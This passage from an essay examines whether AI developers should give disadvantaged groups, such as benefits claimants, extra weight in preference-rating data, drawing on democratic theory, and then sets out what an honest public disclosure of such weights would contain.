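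In the authority role, raters settle a question because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" and recommends this role for political controversies, where reasonable people still disagree. Nobody elected the raters, so their authority rests on being a random or representative sample of the public and on the developer's agreement to be bound by their choices. A compensatory weight makes the sample less representative, so a developer who relies on raters' authority needs a further argument for giving some members of a fair body more votes than others. Coyne mentions one possible argument, that small minorities should have some influence even when their numbers alone would not give them any.

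Coyne recommends separate training pipelines for different questions because the questions call for different roles. Applying a single group weight to every comparison does not fit this advice.

### When a group knows more

*Subjective Isms?* (2024), a paper on detecting abusive language, argues that raters are largely competent only within their own lived experience, and that no guidelines or training can make up for a lack of it. On this view, Black and white raters who disagree about anti-Black racism differ in ability rather than taste, so a developer who wants correct labels should give Black raters more weight on that question. The evidence that affected raters notice insults that others miss supports doing so.

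In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) defend a more demanding version of standpoint epistemology. They describe a standpoint as a set of concepts, habits of attention and skills that people develop by reflecting together on the oppression a group faces and by resisting it. A Black woman with the relevant standpoint may notice that "Strong Black Woman", which sounds like praise, can be a harmful stereotype. Members of a group do not acquire its standpoint automatically, and outsiders can acquire it by joining the group's inquiry.

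If that is right, a group label is only a rough guide to who has the knowledge. Weighting by label would give the full extra weight to a claimant who has never discussed an appeal with anyone, and none to an adviser who has spent ten years fighting appeals alongside claimants. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (2021) adds that whether a marginalised standpoint brings an advantage depends on the context, and that researchers can test whether it does.

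The size of the weight should then depend on the result of the test. Suppose raters judge independently whether an answer would cause a claimant to miss a deadline, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely in advance. If each rater is equally reliable in both cases, a weighted vote is right most often when each rater's weight equals the log-odds that she is right, whether or not she is disadvantaged. If claimants are right 80% of the time and non-claimants 60%, a claimant should count about 3.4 times as much as a non-claimant. On a question where both are right 60% of the time, they should count equally.

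So a developer who gives a group extra weight because its ratings are better evidence has to show that the group judges better, but doesn't have to measure anyone's welfare. Judgment is easier to test than welfare, because the developer could check claimants' verdicts against the appeal rules in an afternoon instead of following people for months.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept extra votes for the better informed only where everyone wants the same thing and differs only in knowledge. When interests differ, they think knowledge should influence a decision through discussion, because expertise doesn't give anyone the right to represent other people's interests. On this view, a developer would let claimants brief the other raters and then count everyone's choices equally.

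Another argument is about how the developer treats the people who have the knowledge. Epistemic injustice, a term from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, means wronging someone as a knower, for example by disbelieving her because of who she is. Coyne points out that a community may do this to groups it excludes from its judgments about facts. Excluding them can be wrong even if including them would not have led to better answers.

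Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Equity*, apply the idea to models that learn preferences. They measure how accurately a model predicts each person's choices, then use measures of income inequality, such as the Gini coefficient, to see how unequal those accuracies are. They aim for equal accuracy. Extra weight could help a model learn a neglected group's choices, but on this argument the developer should stop adding weight once the model predicts them as well as anyone else's. A developer who used to discard claimants' comparisons as noise should now count them fully, but the past exclusion does not justify counting them more than other people's.

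### A say for the people affected

The All Affected Principle holds that a person should have a say in a decision if and only if it affects her interests. Angell and Huseby base it on autonomy. They argue that people should direct their own lives, and so should at least share in making the collective decisions that shape them. From this they derive unequal votes, with each person's weight set separately for each decision in proportion to how much it affects her.

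In their example, three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different person, who is in favour, and slightly to the other two, who are against. With equal votes, every proposal fails by two to one, and each person loses on the proposal she cares about most. If votes are weighted by how much each proposal affects each voter, every proposal passes.

This is an argument for giving claimants extra influence over answers about benefits, and less over answers about yacht insurance, for example. Angell and Huseby also think that a gain in autonomy matters more for someone who has little of it, which strengthens the case for people whose lives are largely controlled by a benefits office. The argument would hold even if claimants sometimes chose badly, because running one's own life includes making mistakes.

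However, a claimant who rates answers for a system she will never use gains no control over her own life. Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer a more basic principle that covers this case: "All individuals should have their interests effectively represented in proportion to their stakes." They add that people should represent themselves wherever possible, with trustees only for those who cannot, such as young children or future generations.

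The right trustee is the person or group most likely to judge someone's interests correctly, which can vary by subject. For example, Brighouse and Fleurbaey think parents are good judges of a child's short-term interests, but that the whole electorate can look after children's long-term political interests, so they do not give parents extra votes on every political question.

Claimants without internet access are like people who cannot vote, although they can speak for themselves. A developer who accepted the principle would first try to recruit them, perhaps through advice centres. If that failed, current claimants might be good trustees for questions about benefits, and debt advisers for questions about debt. Neither group would have a special claim to represent users who ask about medicine doses. Extra weight would then come with a duty to choose on behalf of absent users, and the developer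 would have to explain that duty in the instructions.

Because this argument requires people to be represented "effectively", it also needs some of the evidence it seemed to avoid. A trustee who regularly chooses against the interests of the people she represents is not representing them effectively. The developer therefore needs some reason to think that the chosen raters understand what absent users need, though it does not have to show that the extra weight raises welfare overall.

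### Offsetting power elsewhere

The closest defence of compensatory weights concerns elections. In *Power Inversion Democracy*, Guerrero proposes scoring each citizen's economic, social and epistemic power (the ability to influence what other people believe). The higher a person's score, the less her vote would count. In an illustration with 100 million voters, the most powerful million get votes of strength 1 and the least powerful million get votes of strength 100. The least powerful million then have nearly as much combined voting strength as the most powerful 14 million.

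Guerrero argues that equal votes do not give people equal political power, because some people also fund campaigns, own newspapers or lobby officials. Giving more voting weight to people with less power would offset those advantages. This need not insult anybody, because the weights would not be a judgment about who deserves to rule, and a person's weight would change if their power did. Guerrero also expects the scheme to improve life for the worst-off, but the argument from equal power does not depend on this.

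Part of the argument applies to AI. Wealthy people influence chat systems as investors, as large customers and as writers of much of the text that models learn from. If claimants have little such influence, extra weight on their comparisons would offset a little of the difference. But the imbalance is between groups in society and may not exist between raters. Two people who do the same rating work for the same pay may have equally little power over the developer, even if only one belongs to group D. Guerrero's weights would depend on each person's own score, and a person's weight would fall if she became powerful.

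Other parts of the argument do not apply well to raters. Extra votes help the powerless partly because politicians who need those votes have to learn about people's problems and offer solutions. A rater can only choose between the two responses on her screen, and she cannot vote the developer out. Guerrero also interprets equal consideration as giving equal weight to morally equivalent interests, so a taste for $500 wine counts less than a need for affordable healthcare, but a voice weight does not distinguish between such interests.

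### Past exclusion and small minorities

Rater pools have left some groups out, and extra influence could be a form of redress. Mráz (2023), in *Does Political Equality Require Equal Power?*, notes that extra power now might offset a lack of power in the past. Suppose a group makes up 12% of the population but had only 4% of the influence on a developer's models for two years. To make up the difference over the next two years, it needs 20% of the influence. If it still supplies 4% of the comparisons, they need a weight of 6. After those two years, the developer should lower the group's influence to 12%.

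The raters who receive extra weight as redress may not be the people who were left out. They get the same pay as before and may never learn that their choices count six times. It is hard to see how extra weight that raters don't know about could make amends to anyone.

Small minorities have a claim to extra influence that does not depend on the past. A permanent minority is a group that keeps losing votes because it cannot join a coalition without giving up views central to its identity. Its members have the same voting power as everyone else but get less out of it. Mráz agrees that such groups are sometimes due more than equal power so that their members have equal status. But he thinks political power is a resource people need to pursue their own ideas of justice and a good life, and that everyone should normally have an equal share. An unequal share therefore remains objectionable in one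 respect even when it is justified overall. For this reason, affirmative action should be temporary, and arrangements for permanent minorities should depart from equal power as little as possible.

In Slovenia, members of the Italian and Hungarian minorities vote in the general election and also elect their own representatives to parliament. The Venice Commission's *Report on Dual Voting for Persons Belonging to National Minorities* (2008), from the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, accepts that a history of repression can justify a second vote, at least until the effects of the repression have been largely overcome. But it accepts this only if the same aim can't be achieved by a measure that interferes less with equal voting, and if the arrangement is transitional and covers only a small minority. The state should also review the arrangement periodically.

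A compensatory voice weight would often fail the first of these conditions, because a developer can usually recruit more raters from the group, collect prompts on the subjects that matter to it, or train a separate model for its members without counting anyone's comparisons more than anyone else's. The condition about size also matters, because a weight of 6 gives a group with 4% of the comparisons 20% of the influence, but gives a group with 30% of them 72%.

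A voting system can also protect minorities while giving everyone the same number of votes. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) studies a system in which each voter gets an equal stock of votes to spread over several decisions. Suppose three people disagree with two others on three questions, and each person has three votes. If the majority members each spend one vote per question, the two minority members can put all six of their votes on the question they care about most and win it by six to three. With one vote each per question, they would have lost all three. A developer could give raters a similar option by letting each of them mark a limited number of comparisons as especially important.

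Bengtson and Nielsen (2025) discuss a different standard in *Having enough of a say*: everyone should have enough of a say, whether or not the shares are equal. A developer who adopted it might guarantee every recognised group at least 5% of the influence. A group with 1% of the comparisons would then need a weight of about 5.2, but a group with 6% would get no extra weight, however disadvantaged it was.

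### Does equal respect require equal weights?

The most familiar objection to all these schemes is that equal respect requires equal votes. The philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny hold that unequal voting weights would make citizens' relations unequal. Bengtson replies in *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* that people can still relate as equals when their votes differ in weight, and that unequal weights are sometimes more just.

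Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the usual argument for equal votes assumes that everyone has about the same amount at stake. When stakes are very different, they argue, equal power lets people who hardly care about a decision impose it on people whose lives depend on it, and this shows disrespect. But they reject John Stuart Mill's scheme, which would have given educated people more votes on the grounds that they had better judgment.

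Their reply protects only weights that follow stakes, so a weight that applied to every question would need some other defence against the objection.

### Who decides what justice requires?

Angell and Huseby worry that weighting votes in favour of the badly off may backfire, but they also object to it on democratic grounds. People disagree about what justice requires, and in a democracy they settle the matter together. If officials adjust the votes in advance to promote one theory of justice, they have already made that decision for the citizens. Even citizens who accept the theory have lost their chance to take part in choosing it. Limiting the scheme to societies in which everyone agrees about justice would not help much, because their citizens would have little left to vote on.

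A developer who triples claimants' weight is open to the same complaint. The developer has decided that poverty is the relevant disadvantage and that three is the right multiplier. Users who would have put disability first, or who think everyone should count equally, had no part in the decision.

One reply is that developers cannot avoid the problem by keeping the weights equal, because equal weights also rest on a disputed view of fairness. So does Angell and Huseby's own rule, which assumes that influence should follow how much people are affected. Since somebody has to choose the weights, the objection is best understood as being about who chooses them.

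A developer could put the question to a representative panel whose members each have one vote. Coyne allows for this by suggesting that designers ask which of the three roles should settle conflicts between values. If the panel voted to give claimants' comparisons extra weight, that weight would have an authority the developer could not give it alone. The vote would also supply the further argument that compensatory weights need when raters act as representatives.

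However, the panel might refuse, and a permanent minority would then have lost another vote. Anyone who thinks the minority is owed protection even then must hold that the majority should not decide this, just as constitutions protect basic rights from ordinary votes. The argument then rests on a claim about justice, and the developer should say so openly.

### When a developer claims too much

Suppose a developer announces that its new model "protects low-income users". The developer gave claimants' comparisons a weight of 3 and checked that the reward model now predicted claimants' choices better, but it did not check whether any user appealed in time.

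Coyne calls public accounts of training "misattribution" when they do not match how the training works. The announcement is an example, because it describes an effect on users when the developer changed only whose judgments count. The error is easy to make in good faith, since "we listened to claimants more" sounds similar to "we looked after claimants".

Misattribution can also change who seems responsible. A developer can say that it trusted people who knew better if raters supply evidence, or that it had no right to overrule them if they have authority. Either can be a good defence if it is true. But Coyne warns of what might be called "responsibility laundering", in which a developer claims to have deferred to raters while keeping much of the control. The developer in this example wrote the instructions, picked the prompts and set the weight. If the model then reassures a user who should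 have appealed, and she loses her home, the developer might answer that claimants preferred the reassuring response, which would shift the blame to the group that the weight was supposed to protect.

Screening claimants makes this worse. If a developer selects them for agreement with its staff, as OpenAI did with its InstructGPT raters, and then triples their weight, the extra influence goes to the claimants who think most like that staff. Coyne considers it incoherent to treat raters as independent representatives while selecting them for agreement with the designers.

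A company that doesn't disclose the weights avoids making a false claim, but researchers who reuse the reward model may mistake its scores for the views of the general public. People outside the company also can't object to the choice of groups or ask whether a temporary weighting has ended.

### What honest disclosure would contain

A useful disclosure could fit in a short table. The entries in the right-hand column are invented.

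| Item | What the developer should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Who counts as a member, how the developer knows, and who is missing | People who say they received income-related benefits in the past year; nobody without internet access |
| Weights | The multiplier, the resulting share of influence and the group's population share | A weight of 6, which raises the group's share from 4% to 20%; the group is 12% of adults; review after one year |
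| Role of raters | Extension, evidence or authority, and why | Evidence about harms in benefits advice |
| Questions covered | Where the weight applies | Prompts about benefits and debt; a weight of 1 everywhere else |
| Outcomes measured | What the developer checked, and what it did not | New claimants preferred the weighted model's answers 58% of the time; no data on appeals, income or distress |

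The role given to raters determines what else a developer should report. A developer that treats raters as evidence should report how often the group's judgments were correct. One that treats them as an authority should explain how it chose them, who approved the unequal weights and whether it ever overruled the result. Under extension, the developer should say that the judgments are its own. In every case, it should also report the number of passes through the data and any majority vote taken before training, since both change the effect of a weight.

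Outsiders also need data to check these statements. Gowaikar and colleagues found that several prominent preference datasets, including Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and OpenAI's WebGPT data, do not record which person made each choice. They call on developers to release anonymised rater identifiers. With those identifiers and group labels, a researcher could retrain a reward model without the extra weight and see what changed.

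Group labels can expose people, however. The Venice Commission holds that no voter should have to reveal membership of a minority, but concedes that reserved seats make some declaration unavoidable. A developer could publish totals for each group, let auditors see individual records in confidence, and allow raters to decline to be labelled. Raters who decline would get the ordinary weight, so a group's published share of influence should include only the members who agreed to be labelled.
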